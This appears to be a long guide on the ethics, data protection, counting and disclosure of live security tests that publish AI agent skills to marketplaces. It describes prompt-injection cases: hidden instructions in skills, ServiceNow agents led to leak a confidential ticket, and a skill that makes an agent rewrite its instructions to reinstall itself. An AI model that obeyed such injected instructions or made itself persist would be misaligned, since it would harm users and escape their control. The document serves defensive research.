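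Researchers can filter out some of this. In one of the guide's examples, about 7 per cent of a month's downloads of the testing tool pytest came from something other than pip, the standard Python installer. But build servers use pip too, and PyPI Stats, a site that publishes the figures, has no easy way to separate their downloads from people's. According to the site, mirrors are also likely to inflate the counts of little-used packages in particular, and a new test package has very few users.

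Marketplaces count installs differently. skills.sh counts installation events and removes repeats only within the same hour, according to its *Privacy* page. ClawHub counts unique users who have reported at least one installation, according to OpenClaw, and doesn't lower the count when someone uninstalls. Someone who installs a skill on Monday and again on Tuesday therefore counts twice on skills.sh and once on ClawHub. ClawHub's count can also be too low because, according to its *Telemetry* page, the tool reports nothing for users who aren't logged in or who have switched reporting off.

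Runs are better evidence that an attack worked, but they are a poor measure of how many people it worked on. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports about 3,900 executions of its test skill on ClawHub in six days, in more than 50 cities. The skill managed email and meetings, and it sent a callback each time an agent used it. Those executions could have come from about 3,900 people who each ran the skill once, or from about 217 who each ran it three times a day for all six days. Silverfort collected usernames and could have narrowed this down, but it published only the total.

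### Zenity's 1.7 million installs

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a password-stealing campaign on skills.sh that came to light in August 2026. It reports more than 1.7 million installs for one family of skills, which imitated those of an AI tool called Paperclip. It also warns that these installs are not unique users and that Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

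The total of 1.7 million installs is the sum of the counters for several related skills, some of which showed nearly 300,000 installs each. The skills were in one repository and referred to one another, so many users probably installed several together. An archived page from July lists six of them. If everyone had installed all six, the total would represent about 283,000 installations of the set, and that number would still include repeat and automated installs.

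Many of those installations may never have run anything harmful. The counters were running by 5 July, and the attackers didn't add malicious instructions to the skills until 11 July. Even then, the instructions were in a set-up document that an agent would open only to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs advises defenders to treat a computer as compromised if the malicious code ran, and otherwise to investigate the installation as an exposure.

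Later accounts left out much of this caution. TechRadar put "victims" and "1.7 million downloads" in its headline, though its article says the installs weren't unique users. The Next Web called the same figure both installs and downloads in one sentence. The company's own press release, Zenity (2026), is less careful than its researchers' report. It cites more than 250,000 installs of one malicious skill as proof that attackers can achieve "significant adoption".

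### Lanyado's empty package

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that AI models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which didn't exist. He uploaded an empty package under that name to see whether anyone would download it. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, he reports more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months.

He also uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name, which no person had any reason to want, to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. This was a sensible check, but his post doesn't give the dummy's count. The comparison is also imperfect, because some scanners may be more likely to download a package whose name resembles a well-known product than one named with random letters.

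The package contained no code to send a callback, so the downloads show only that PyPI served the file, not that anything ran or that an AI model's advice caused the download. Lanyado found installation instructions for the package in a repository of Alibaba's research, and people or build servers could have followed those without consulting a model. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) nevertheless reported that developers had "downloaded and installed" it thousands of times because of the AI's bad advice. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI article, is more careful about the cause and reports more than 15,000 downloads, about half of Lanyado's figure, but neither account explains the difference.

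Lanyado did establish that models repeated the invented name, that nobody had registered it, and that at least one large company's instructions pointed to it. These findings are useful and do not depend on the 30,000 figure.

Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido inferred more from a much smaller count. In January 2026 he registered an npm package name that a model had invented. The name had spread to 237 repositories from the same collection that later accepted AIR's skill. Eriksen says in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that an unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners on its first day, then none. His got about 74, then one to four a day for the next five days. He attributes those 12 later downloads to agents following skills. That is plausible, but the download figures would look the same if people had copied the command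 themselves.

### A worked count

Suppose a test skill shows 5,000 downloads, and the researcher's server receives 1,900 callbacks. Each installation has its own random number, which it sends with every callback. The researcher traces 300 callbacks to scanners' test machines, using network addresses that the scanner makers have confirmed as theirs. Another 400 repeat a number the server has already seen, which leaves 1,200 distinct installs.

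The researcher should remove callbacks from scanners before counting repeats. Scanners also send repeat callbacks, and subtracting those twice would make the total too low.

The researcher can now claim that the payload ran in about 1,200 distinct installs, after removing 300 callbacks attributed to scanners. If another 100 of the installs might belong to scanners that nobody identified, the honest figure is 1,100 to 1,200. Several tempting claims don't follow:

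- "We reached 1,200 people." Some people install a skill on two computers or reinstall it. With an average of 1.5 installs each, there were 800 people.
- "Nearly a quarter of users ran it." Dividing 1,200 by 5,000 gives 24 per cent, but the 5,000 includes robots and repeat downloads, which the researcher has removed from the 1,200 as far as possible.
- "The other 3,800 were safe." Many of those downloads had no user behind them, and some real users may have run the payload behind a firewall that blocked the callback.
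- "We could have taken over 1,200 computers." The callbacks prove that one harmless action worked, with whatever permissions each agent had.

Anyone who reads the test script can also inflate the count by sending thousands of fake callbacks to the server address in it, much as O'Reilly faked downloads on ClawHub. The server should limit how many callbacks it accepts from one source, and the researcher should look into any sudden burst before counting it.

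### What the callback should carry

The researcher controls what each callback contains, and more revealing contents don't always prove more.

| The callback carries | What it can prove | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed message, which the server adds to a plain counter | The payload ran, and how many messages arrived | Nothing beyond the connection itself |
| A random one-time token | How many distinct installs ran the payload | Very little, if the server stores nothing else |
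| The company domain from an email address | The payload reached an account at that company | The employer, and the person too if the company is tiny |
| A hashed email address | How many distinct addresses the payload found | The address, to anyone who can guess it |
| The email address | The same, plus a way to write to the owner | A name, often an employer, and a list worth stealing |

A plain counter is enough to show that an attack can happen. To count how many installs ran the payload, the smallest useful addition is a token, a random number that the script creates for this test alone on its first run and saves in the skill's own folder. Repeat runs send the same token, so the researcher can recognise them but can't look up whose token it is. Unlike a plain counter, this requires the script to write one small file to the user's computer.

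Hashing an email address protects it less than many people expect. A hash is a code calculated from a piece of text, and the same text always gives the same code. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Work addresses are especially easy to guess because many companies use one pattern for all their staff's addresses.

Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing. But if the key is in the script, any user can read it, and if it is on the server, the script has to send the server the real address first.

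To show that a test reached corporate accounts, a researcher needs at most the domain of each email address, and the script can remove the rest of the address before sending anything. The domain still identifies a company that fell for the test, so the researcher should publish a total and name no companies.

### Which claims need an email address

Very few tests need real users' personal data. To show that a payload could steal an email address, a researcher can have it steal one from their own test account. Counting installs requires only a token. Email addresses add little even when counting agents. AIR counted agents by the email addresses they sent back, but one person's three agents may all send the same address, and an agent with two accounts could send either.

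Distinct email addresses give a closer count of people than tokens do, because someone who reinstalls the skill gets a new token but keeps the same address. Collecting addresses is also the only design that lets a researcher write to a sample of the owners and ask whether they remember installing the skill.

The other good reason to collect email addresses is debriefing. An agent may run the payload overnight, when nobody is there to see the on-screen message, but an email would reach its owner the next morning. Researchers have to weigh this benefit against the risk of holding a list of people whose agents follow strangers' instructions, which would be very useful to a criminal.

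The on-screen message can usually link to a page where people can leave an address if they choose, and the script can save a short explanation beside the skill for anyone who missed the message. The message should also display the user's token, so that someone who wants their record deleted can quote it without giving their name.

### IP addresses and server logs

Web servers commonly log the IP address and time of every callback, even an empty one. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that an IP address can be personal data even if it changes between sessions, provided the website's operator has a legal way to have the user identified.

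IP addresses are a poor way to count people, and a researcher who keeps them takes on legal duties. npm recorded 3.1 million IP addresses using its registry in one month, but pointed out that some belonged to robots and others were shared by thousands of people at a company or university.

Hashing IP addresses doesn't solve this. IPv4, the older and still common format, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can hash every one and find the match unless the operator has added a secret value before hashing. The *CLI Reference* for skills.sh tells users that skills.sh collects no personal or device information, but its privacy page describes a code derived from the IP address, which it uses to spot repeats. That code is at least arguably personal data while it exists. Researchers should avoid promising users that they collect "nothing".

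It is better to switch off logging before the test and check that the hosting company has done the same, because it may keep its own logs. If the researchers want to report countries, the server can convert each IP address to a country on arrival and discard the address. City-level maps like Silverfort's need more care because one dot in a small town, combined with the name of a local employer, could identify someone.

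### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to a company outside the EU if it offers a service, even a free one, to people there or monitors their behaviour. A test skill advertised in Europe could easily fall under it. Britain has a very similar law.

A researcher who collects personal data needs a lawful basis. Consent won't work, because people can't consent to a test they don't know about. Most companies would have to rely on legitimate interests, which means showing that they have a genuine purpose, that they need the data for it, and that the interests of the people affected don't outweigh it. Email addresses often aren't necessary, since researchers could use a token to count the people reached. Showing that people's interests don't outweigh the purpose is also difficult, because that depends partly on what they reasonably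 expect, and people wouldn't expect a design tool to send their email address to a security company.

The researcher also has to give notice. When data comes directly from a person, Article 13 requires the notice at the time of collection, even if the person doesn't know about the collection. The Court of Justice took this approach in December 2025, in a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. Emailing everyone three weeks later would therefore be too late.

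Researchers can notify users promptly without spoiling the experiment, because by the time the payload runs, the user has already made the choice being studied. The on-screen message can appear just before the callback and link to a page that gives the company's name and contact details, the purpose and lawful basis, who will receive the data, how long the company will keep it, and the user's rights, including the right to object and to complain to a regulator. If nobody is at the screen, the notice may not reach anyone, which is another reason to collect no personal data.

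The GDPR also requires the researcher to collect only the data the stated purpose needs (minimisation) and to delete it, or make it truly anonymous, once that purpose is over (storage limitation). It sets no standard number of days, so the researcher has to choose a period and be able to justify it. If someone steals the data, the company generally has 72 hours after finding out to tell the regulator, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

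A separate EU rule, best known for cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's device, unless that is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. Reading an email address from an agent's settings probably breaks this rule. Saving a token may break it too, so a plain counter is the legally safest design, and a researcher who wants tokens needs a lawyer's opinion first. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening parts of both laws, so the lawyer should check which changes are in force on the day of the test.

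### The research exemptions and their limits

The GDPR makes several allowances for scientific research, which can include privately funded work. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it longer, and refuse to delete it if deletion would seriously impair the research. Member states can also limit some rights, such as people's right to see their data.

In return, researchers need safeguards, and they must use data that doesn't identify anyone whenever that would serve the purpose. None of these allowances removes the need for a lawful basis. Article 14 also exempts researchers from giving notice when doing so would be impossible or would seriously impair the research, but it covers only data obtained from someone other than the person concerned, which excludes a callback from the user's own computer.

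A company should also be wary of calling its test scientific research. A regulator would look for a method, ethical oversight and a question that matters to others, and a test whose main output is a product launch has little of these.

### A one-page data plan

The researcher should complete a plan like the one below before applying for ethics review. This version is for a test that counts how many distinct installs run a payload, and it assumes the lawyer has approved the use of tokens.

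| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The payload ran in a stated number of distinct installs |
| Data collected | A random token, the date and the skill's version |
| Data refused | Email addresses, usernames, computer names, folder names and file contents |
| IP addresses | The server limits repeat traffic in memory and writes no addresses to disk. The hosting company confirms in writing what it logs and for how long |
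| Lawful basis | Legitimate interests, with a written assessment that explains why a plain counter isn't enough |
| Notice | An on-screen message before the callback, showing the token and linking to the full notice |
| Unexpected data | The server discards any callback with extra contents and ends the test. Staff record that it happened, but not what it contained |
| Access | Two named people, using encrypted storage |
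| Requests | Users quote their token to see or delete their record. A named person answers within a week |
| Checking | An outside reviewer recounts the installs from the tokens before deletion |
| Deletion | The team deletes tokens and backups 30 days after the test ends, and someone outside the team confirms it. Only a legal claim can delay this, and only for the records it concerns |
| Data kept | Totals by unit, with the number of callbacks removed and the reasons |
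| Theft or loss | A named person decides the same day whether to notify the regulator and the users |

The right to see and delete one's record has a precedent on ClawHub. An older version of OpenClaw's ClawHub documentation describes a private page where users could view, export and delete the installation data held about them. A research team that stores only tokens can offer much the same through a simple web form, as long as it explains that it can't find a record for anyone who has lost their token.

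## Tell the people who can act, and in what order

A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw usually writes to one vendor. After a live demonstration, the researcher also owes an explanation to the people whose agents ran the skill, the maintainers who approved it, and perhaps a brand and several employers. The researcher should first tell the people who can prevent harm, and tell the press last.

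The schedule below suits a small test that has the marketplace's permission. Day 0 is the day the test ends, whether or not it ends as planned. The periods are suggestions, not an industry standard.

| When | Who | What they need | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the start | The marketplace's head of security, someone senior at any project whose reviewers the test will deceive, and the owner of any brand it imitates | The plan, the skill's files and the power to stop the test | Until they agree. Silence means no |
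| Two working days before the start | The national response team and the hosting company | The skill's name, the callback address, the dates and a phone number that someone always answers | No reply needed |
| When the payload runs | The user | A debriefing and a way to remove the skill | No deadline |
| Day 0 | Maintainers who reviewed the skill, the marketplace, and any site with a copy | The exact files to remove | Two days, then a reminder |
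| Day 1 | The imitated brand, and employers whose accounts or networks appeared | What happened, when, and how to recognise it | At least two weeks before publication |
| By day 3 | Scanner makers and agent makers | A technical report they can reproduce privately | Two weeks to say what they will change, and up to 90 days before bypass details come out |
| Two weeks before publication | Every organisation above | The draft passages about them, and the date | Two weeks to correct facts, with no veto |

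On this schedule, the researcher can publish the general finding about a month after the test. If the payload does something unintended, the researcher should contact affected users, their employers and the national response team within hours, even before working out what went wrong.

### Before the test starts

Warning everyone in advance would ruin some tests, but researchers can still tell someone with authority over the people they plan to deceive. At a marketplace, they can tell the head of security, who can keep the plan from the staff who review uploads. Wu and Lu eventually accepted that they should have approached the Linux community's leaders in this way. A repository with only two maintainers has nobody senior to ask, so researchers should use a repository of their own.

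Scanner makers are an exception if the test measures whether their product catches the skill, because a maker who knows the skill's name could block it by name. Researchers can tell them after the test ends, provided the payload is harmless and the test is short.

Most countries have a national response team that helps organisations deal with computer attacks. The team can't authorise the test, but if researchers tell it about the test beforehand, it can explain straight away when a company's security staff ask about a callback to an unknown server. It can also warn its counterparts abroad if the skill spreads. In some countries, such as Belgium, the law gives the team a larger role.

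### The first days after the test

Maintainers who approved the skill need an apology, the location of the file and a ready-made change that removes it. They also need a list of everything else the research team has submitted, under any account. After the University of Minnesota study, Linux developers no longer knew which of the group's patches to trust. A complete list won't persuade everyone, but maintainers can use it to start checking the team's submissions.

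The researcher should also ask the maintainers how they want to appear in the published account. Naming a volunteer who approved one bad file among hundreds adds nothing to the finding and could bring that person a lot of abuse.

A brand that agreed to be imitated still needs to know when the test ends, because confused customers will contact its support staff. The researcher should tell the brand how many installs the test reached, who controls any lookalike address and how long they will keep it.

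Researchers who find a real impersonation also need to tell the brand being imitated. In the campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh on 1 August 2026, the attacker had registered a lookalike web address on 2 July and copied the genuine Paperclip project's source code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. A project that learns of such a copy can complain to GitHub and warn its users. A researcher may have to contact many brands, since the most prolific publisher in the study of 157 malicious skills had imitated 85.

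A researcher who collects only random tokens won't know which employers the test reached. If a company's name does appear in the data, its security team needs the time of the callback, its contents, the address it went to and a description of the skill's files. The team can then close any investigation it has opened and search for other copies of the skill. A lawyer should read the notice to the company first, because it says that the researcher's code ran on the company's computer.

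The letter to the company shouldn't name the employee. The company may still identify the employee from its own logs, so researchers should tell the employee first, and the letter should ask the company not to punish anyone for falling for the test. The company might punish them anyway, which is another reason not to collect company names unless the claim depends on them.

### Debriefing users

Users should get an explanation when the payload runs rather than on publication day. Otherwise, someone who notices an odd connection may spend an evening changing passwords. Telling users early can hurt the research, because the first users may post about the test and warn later ones, but the harm is small in a test that stops after 29 installs or 48 hours.

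The script should display the message directly, because an agent asked to pass it on might shorten it, or treat it as suspicious and leave it out.

An unexpected message about a security test also looks very much like a scam. It therefore shouldn't ask anyone to click a link, log in or run a command, and it should give people a way to check it that doesn't depend on the message. For an invented company and skill, it could read:

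> This was a security test. You installed a skill called Meeting Notes Helper, which Example Security published to find out whether people would run a skill from an unknown publisher. The skill is sending us a random number, 48213907, with today's date and the skill's version. Our server receives your IP address, as any website does, but doesn't store it. The skill doesn't read your files, messages or passwords. It will do nothing more, and you can delete it in the usual way. The skill's marketplace page carries the same notice, so you can check that this one is real. We're sorry we didn't ask you first, but asking would have changed the result. The "Skill test" page on our main website has our privacy notice, your rights and a phone number. You can quote your number there if you want us to delete your record.

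The message doesn't tell users what they should have noticed, and it doesn't mention the company's products. Someone who has just learned that a security company tricked them is unlikely to welcome a sales pitch from it. The wording has to match what the script does, so the reviewers should compare the two.

### When the researcher kept no contact details

A researcher who kept no addresses shouldn't try to identify people just to debrief them. There are other ways to reach most of them:

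- The marketplace can message the accounts that installed the skill without giving the researcher any names, if its records link installs to accounts.
- The listing can stay up as a page of explanation after the skill itself has gone.
- The explanation saved beside the skill, and the skill's final version, can reach people who missed the on-screen message.
- The callback address can show the same notice, for anyone who finds it in a log and looks it up.
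- Directories that copied the listing can add the notice or delete their copy.

Some people will still miss all of these, and the ethics reviewers should hear about that gap before they agree to waive consent.

### How quickly marketplaces act

Marketplaces have mostly acted on reports of malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 98,380 skills and reported 157 malicious ones to the marketplaces before publishing *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, the current version of their paper. The marketplaces removed 147 (93.6 per cent) within 30 days and have since removed or delisted the other ten.

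Their evidence probably helped, since two people had independently judged each skill malicious. In ambiguous cases, such as tools for legitimate security testing, they made no public accusation and let the maintainers decide. A marketplace that receives a list of raw scanner alerts has to check each one itself.

After a separate survey of 31,132 skills, platforms removed more than a hundred. The researchers reported every skill they considered high-risk but don't say how many they reported. They had put 1,619 skills in their highest severity group, so if they reported all of those, most probably stayed up.

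Vercel and GitHub were much faster in August 2026, when they took down the skills.sh campaign within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Some installed copies were hard to remove. The Next Web reports that one dangerous skill included a command for the agent to rewrite its own basic instructions so that it would reinstall the skill after a user deleted it.

Attackers can also come back with a new listing. ClawHub removed a fake version of its own management tool on 3 February 2026, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a variant with almost the same name that was still active and had nearly 100 installs. Liu and colleagues accept that their perfect removal rate is evidence of responsiveness rather than prevention. When they counted again later in 2026, they found about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as before.

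### Why a design is harder to change than a listing

A marketplace can remove a malicious listing on its own in a few minutes, and hardly anyone except the attacker will object. Changing how an agent treats the text it reads takes engineering work, may break tools that customers rely on, and requires the vendor to agree that something is wrong. Researchers shouldn't expect scanner or agent makers to act as quickly as a marketplace.

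Even a repair to ordinary code can take longer. *Vercel’s Security Incident and a Skills.sh Vulnerability*, by cjlludwig, describes a flaw in the skills.sh code that was reported in March 2026 on a public GitHub page. Another developer proposed a partial fix within days, but a month later the skills.sh team hadn't reviewed it. The flaw may have been less urgent than a password stealer, and a private report to the company's security staff might have got a quicker answer.

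The clearest comparison is with ServiceNow, whose software many large organisations use to handle support requests. In 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which looks for risky settings in cloud software, reported two problems with ServiceNow's AI agents.

The first arose because the agents could pass tasks to one another. Costello set up some agents and an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. He hid instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to handle it, the agent got a more powerful agent to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket. The agents were using the administrator's permissions, and ServiceNow's protection against such attacks was on throughout.

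Costello demonstrated this to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his post. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, they replied that the system was working "as designed". ServiceNow did update its documentation, as The Hacker News (2025) also reports, and emailed customers about the risk, crediting Costello and AppOmni. In early 2026, agents could still recruit one another by default.

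Costello told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to have a person approve the agents' actions, which would defeat much of the purpose of automating the work. He thought customers should at least have to switch the feature on themselves. AppOmni's post also recommends existing settings, such as requiring approval for powerful tools and keeping agents with different duties in separate teams. ServiceNow could presumably have made some of these the default, though this would have disrupted customers who relied on the old behaviour. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of attack, so it benefits if customers don't trust the defaults.

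ServiceNow handled the second problem differently. The flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, let an outsider impersonate a user with only that person's email address. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* says ServiceNow acknowledged the report immediately. A week later, ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to customers who run their own, according to The Hacker News (2026). The details became public in January.

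The same researcher sent both reports to the same company, which patched the flaw that nobody could defend as a feature. For the other, customers were best placed to act because they could change their own settings once they knew about the risk. A researcher who expects an "as designed" reply should therefore include safer settings in the first report and ask the vendor to send them to customers. Costello got the warning email after testing agents he had set up himself, without needing strangers to run anything.

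### Flaws that no patch will fix

A prompt injection is text that an agent should treat as information but instead follows as an instruction. One succeeded against ServiceNow's agents, and malicious skills often work the same way. Researchers disagree about whether to report each successful injection privately before publishing it.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, argued against the practice in April 2025. In his mbgsec post, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he says blocking one prompt does little for users because someone will find another, often the same day. When a vendor then calls the problem fixed, customers relax even though the agent is as easy to hijack as before. He sees the underlying weakness as a trade-off between an agent's power and its safety, and thinks customers need vivid public examples to decide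 whether to accept it.

Bargury compares prompt injections to malware. Security companies share a new virus quickly so that others can block it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft and waiting for a Windows patch. He reserves private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture that a vendor can correct.

He is right that a 90-day silence over one sentence of English makes little sense. Criminals already know the technique, and users who don't know about the risk can't reduce it. Vendors can also use private disclosure to hide an embarrassing weakness for months without fixing it.

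Attack prompts are harder to share safely than malware. Bargury notes that companies usually publish a malware file's hash, a fingerprint that lets others recognise the file without having a copy. A hash is almost useless for recognising a prompt, because changing one word changes the hash. Publishing the prompt itself helps defenders more, but it also gives attackers a working copy.

Researchers also can't always tell from outside whether a vendor could fix something. Costello's two reports were both about ServiceNow's agents, and one led to a patch within a week. Researchers can find out by sending the vendor a short private notice. Even a refusal is useful, because they can publish it and tell customers not to wait for a fix.

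Private notice also helps when a vendor can't fix the cause but can limit the damage. After Zenity's report, Vercel and GitHub couldn't stop agents from obeying bad instructions, but they removed the files containing those instructions. This need not conflict with Bargury's argument, since he objects to secrecy about weaknesses that will remain, and a marketplace can take down a listing.

Two weeks is a reasonable compromise for a live demonstration. The researcher asks each agent maker and scanner maker whether it will change anything, and by when. If a maker says no or doesn't reply, the researcher publishes the general risk and the safer settings as soon as the other recipients have checked the draft. If a maker gives a firm date for a real fix, the researcher can reasonably wait longer to publish the bypass, but not to publish the warning.

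Bargury's argument is about vendors who would rather not discuss a weakness. The users, maintainers and employers had no part in creating that weakness, so the argument is no reason for a researcher to skip telling them.

### How much of the attack to publish

The public warning and the attack instructions don't have to come out together.

| Detail | When to release it |
|---|---|
| The type of attack, the products and versions tested, which checks failed, and safer settings | In the first public account |
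| The test skill's name, its hash and the callback address | To affected organisations on day 0 or 1, and to everyone in the first public account |
| How the skill got past a particular scanner | After a fix, or after 90 days at most |
| The working skill, and wording that took skill or effort to develop | Never publicly, but on request to researchers whose identity and purpose someone has checked |
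| Names of users, employers and individual reviewers | Never, unless they ask |

The hash is useful for a test skill because the researcher, unlike a criminal, won't alter the file to avoid detection. A company can search its computers for exact copies, and a security team that logged the callback can match the address.

The 90-day wait should be shorter if criminals are already using the same bypass. Google's seven-day deadline for flaws under active attack is a sensible model. If the scanner is open source, as Cisco's is, the wait can also end early once the maker publishes a fix. Anyone can then read the change and work out what the scanner used to miss, so keeping quiet mostly disadvantages users who haven't updated.

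Liu and colleagues offer a practical way to handle the most sensitive material. They published totals, labels and detection scripts but withheld authors' names, repository addresses and decoded payloads. Anyone who wants the full malicious samples must give their institution and intended use, promise not to share the samples, and acknowledge the samples' disclosure status. They also did not redistribute their list of 4,287 suspicious skills, which could have served as a catalogue of malware.

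They printed some of the hidden instructions, with the attackers' addresses replaced. In ordinary software, turning a few lines of description into a working exploit takes a lot more work. But 84 per cent of the vulnerabilities they labelled were in the skills' main instruction files, where an English sentence can be the attack. Their examples are crude enough that an attacker could write something similar in a minute, so printing them probably did little harm. The fourth skill that Judson and Hess wrote to get past the scanners took hours of trial and error, and publishing wording like that would save an attacker that time.

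Withholding the working skill makes the researcher's claim harder to check, which matters more if the researcher also sells a defence against the attack. An outside reviewer can partly solve this by running the skill privately before publication and confirming what it does.

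## Write the public report, and judge other people's

Readers who can't have the working skill need other ways to judge a live demonstration. The public report should state who agreed to the test, what ran on people's computers, how the team got its numbers and what is still online. Editors, marketplaces and buyers can check other people's reports against the same list.

### What the report should state

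The last column shows who already asks for something similar. "Suggestion" marks items that go beyond the main disclosure standard and the security conferences' rules.

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it | Who already asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the test set out to show, and what would have disproved it | Otherwise any result can pass for a success | Suggestion |
| Systems and dates | Products, versions, models, and when the listing was public | Agents and scanners change within weeks | ISO/IEC 29147, for affected products |
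| Permissions | Who agreed to what, who refused, and whom nobody asked | A marketplace can't consent for its users' computers | Conferences, in part |
| Ethics review | Who reviewed the test, which version they saw, and what changed later | Approval covers only the design the reviewers saw | IEEE S&P, for research on people |
| Payload | What it did, what it couldn't do, and the private runs behind that claim | Nobody can check the word "harmless" on its own | Suggestion |
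| Recruitment | Ads and their cost, borrowed popularity, the intended audience | Marketing changes who installs a skill, and how many | Suggestion |
| Reach | Unit, counting method, exclusions and likely range | Headlines turn installs into people | Suggestion |
| Outside check | Who recounted or reran what, and who paid them | Usually only the researchers hold the logs | Suggestion |
| Data | Fields collected, who had access, how long the team kept them, and the deletion date | Users need to know what a leak could expose | GDPR, in the notice to users |
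| Notifications | Who heard, on what date, and what they replied | Readers can see whether anyone had time to act | Conferences, mainly for vendors |
| Removal | When the listing came down, which copies remain, who controls the callback address | Old copies may still run | Suggestion |
| Side effects | What the team looked for, where, and what it found | A team that never looked will also report none | Conferences ask about risks; reporting the outcome is a suggestion |
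| Interests | Funding, shares, and products that benefit | Readers learn which claims to check first | IEEE S&P |

ISO/IEC 29147 describes what vendors should include in a security advisory, but it doesn't cover researchers who have deceived a vendor's customers. USENIX Security requires an ethics section in every paper. In recent calls for papers, IEEE S&P also asks authors to state whether an ethics board reviewed research on people, explain how they disclosed vulnerabilities, and declare competing interests.

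The report should also include any refusals. If one marketplace refused to allow the test and the team moved to another, readers should know, because the first marketplace may have had a good reason.

"We saw no side effects" is weak evidence that there were none if the server received only a fixed callback, which wouldn't reveal a crashed session or a worried call to an IT department. The report should say where the team looked for side effects, such as comments on the listing and enquiries to the national response team.

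A report that gives a percentage should also give its denominator, and should state any exclusions in the same sentence. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) ran a new detector on three marketplaces. According to their introduction, reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, with a precision of 83 per cent. But 131 is 36 per cent of 359 and 83 per cent of about 158, so the researchers presumably left some of the flagged skills out of the calculation, perhaps duplicates or tools for legitimate security testing.

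### Ethics statements in three studies without live users

Three 2026 studies of skills used published listings and ran nothing on strangers' agents. Their opening pages, which are all that many people read, mainly cover notifying marketplaces and the risk of publishing harmful material.

Liu and colleagues warn on the first page of *Agent Skills in the Wild* that the paper contains harmful code patterns, and state that they reported critical findings to platform maintainers before publication. To help assess risk, they also collected the account age, followers and repositories of each skill author. Researchers who only read listings can therefore still build profiles of people, and they should explain what happens to those profiles.

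Etteib and colleagues state that they reported every finding, not only the critical ones, to all three marketplaces. They put offensive tools, such as those security testers use against other systems, in a separate category unless the tools attack their own user, which protects legitimate authors from false accusations. They also publish the confirmed malicious skills with their labels, which lets others check the judgements but makes working samples easier to find.

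Koc and colleagues pay more attention to what a published dataset could leak. They redacted 387 values that looked like passwords or keys, then scanned the text again and found none. They cite ClawHub's licence as permission to share the content. They explain that findings from SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, are "not accusations", and that ClawHub's verdicts come from an automated review, not people. A similar report should also state whether anyone warned the owners of the keys, because redaction doesn't help an owner whose key is still in the original listing.

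These researchers published no skill of their own, so they had no callbacks to count, no users to debrief and nothing to take down. The items on payload, recruitment, reach and removal apply only when a team publishes a skill for live users. Other items become broader in such a test, because permission concerns the users and their employers, side effects happen on strangers' computers, and notification has to go well beyond the marketplace. A researcher who copies the usual sentence about responsible disclosure from a listing study will leave out most of what a live user would want to know.

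### AIR's June report against the list

AIR published *The Story of Skills*, by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, on 22 June 2026. The marks below are based on press accounts, a summary by AIR's investor, and an article by Hoppe, who worked from the original. "Not found" means the item is missing from these sources, though it may be in AIR's own text.

| Item | Mark | What the accounts give |
|---|---|---|
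| Claim | Stated | Clean scans, GitHub stars and an open-source reputation would all fail to expose one bad skill |
| Systems and dates | Partly stated | The scanners' makers and the publication date, but no versions and no date for the change to the outside page |
| Permissions | Not found | The maintainers accepted the skill, but it's unclear whether they knew about the test |
| Ethics review | Not found | Nothing |
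| Payload | Partly stated | It sent the user's email address and did nothing else, but there are no results from private runs |
| Recruitment | Partly stated | The repository, the Instagram ad and its audience, but not the ad's cost or how many installs it produced |
| Reach | Partly stated | Roughly 26,000 agents, counted from the emails they sent, with no exclusions or range |
| Outside check | Not found | The Hacker News treats the figure as unconfirmed |
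| Data | Partly stated | Email addresses, but not who could see them or when AIR would delete them |
| Notifications | Not found | No dates and no replies |
| Removal | Not found | Hoppe found the file still online in September |
| Side effects | Not found | Nothing on what AIR looked for |
| Interests | Partly stated | AIR promotes its managed marketplace at the end, but its funding doesn't appear |

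These marks measure what readers of the coverage can check, not how carefully AIR worked, and AIR published before this list existed. AIR could fill several of the gaps by adding a paragraph. For example, it could say when it sent its notifications and whether it deleted the email addresses without revealing anything about the attack.

Hoppe reports that, by AIR's own account, the experiment took less than an hour to prepare, which makes the missing safety tests more of a concern. If that time covers everything before publication, AIR had little time to test the payload on different agents. But it may cover only writing the skill, and AIR could have tested the payload later, while people were installing the skill.

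The lack of a removal record also affects users. Tessl, another skill registry, still listed the skill in late July, about five weeks after AIR's report, and showed it as passing all 16 validation checks. Those checks cover structure and formatting, not safety, but a user could easily mistake "Passed" for approval.

Hoppe's article is a good model for writing about someone else's test. He traced the skill's submission, review and file on GitHub, and he tells readers which statements he verified and which come from AIR alone.

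### What holds without the 26,000 figure

AIR's central finding is that an outside page can change after a scan, and this doesn't depend on a number. Public records support much of it for AIR's own skill. Anyone can read the file, see where its links lead and look up at least one clean scan result.

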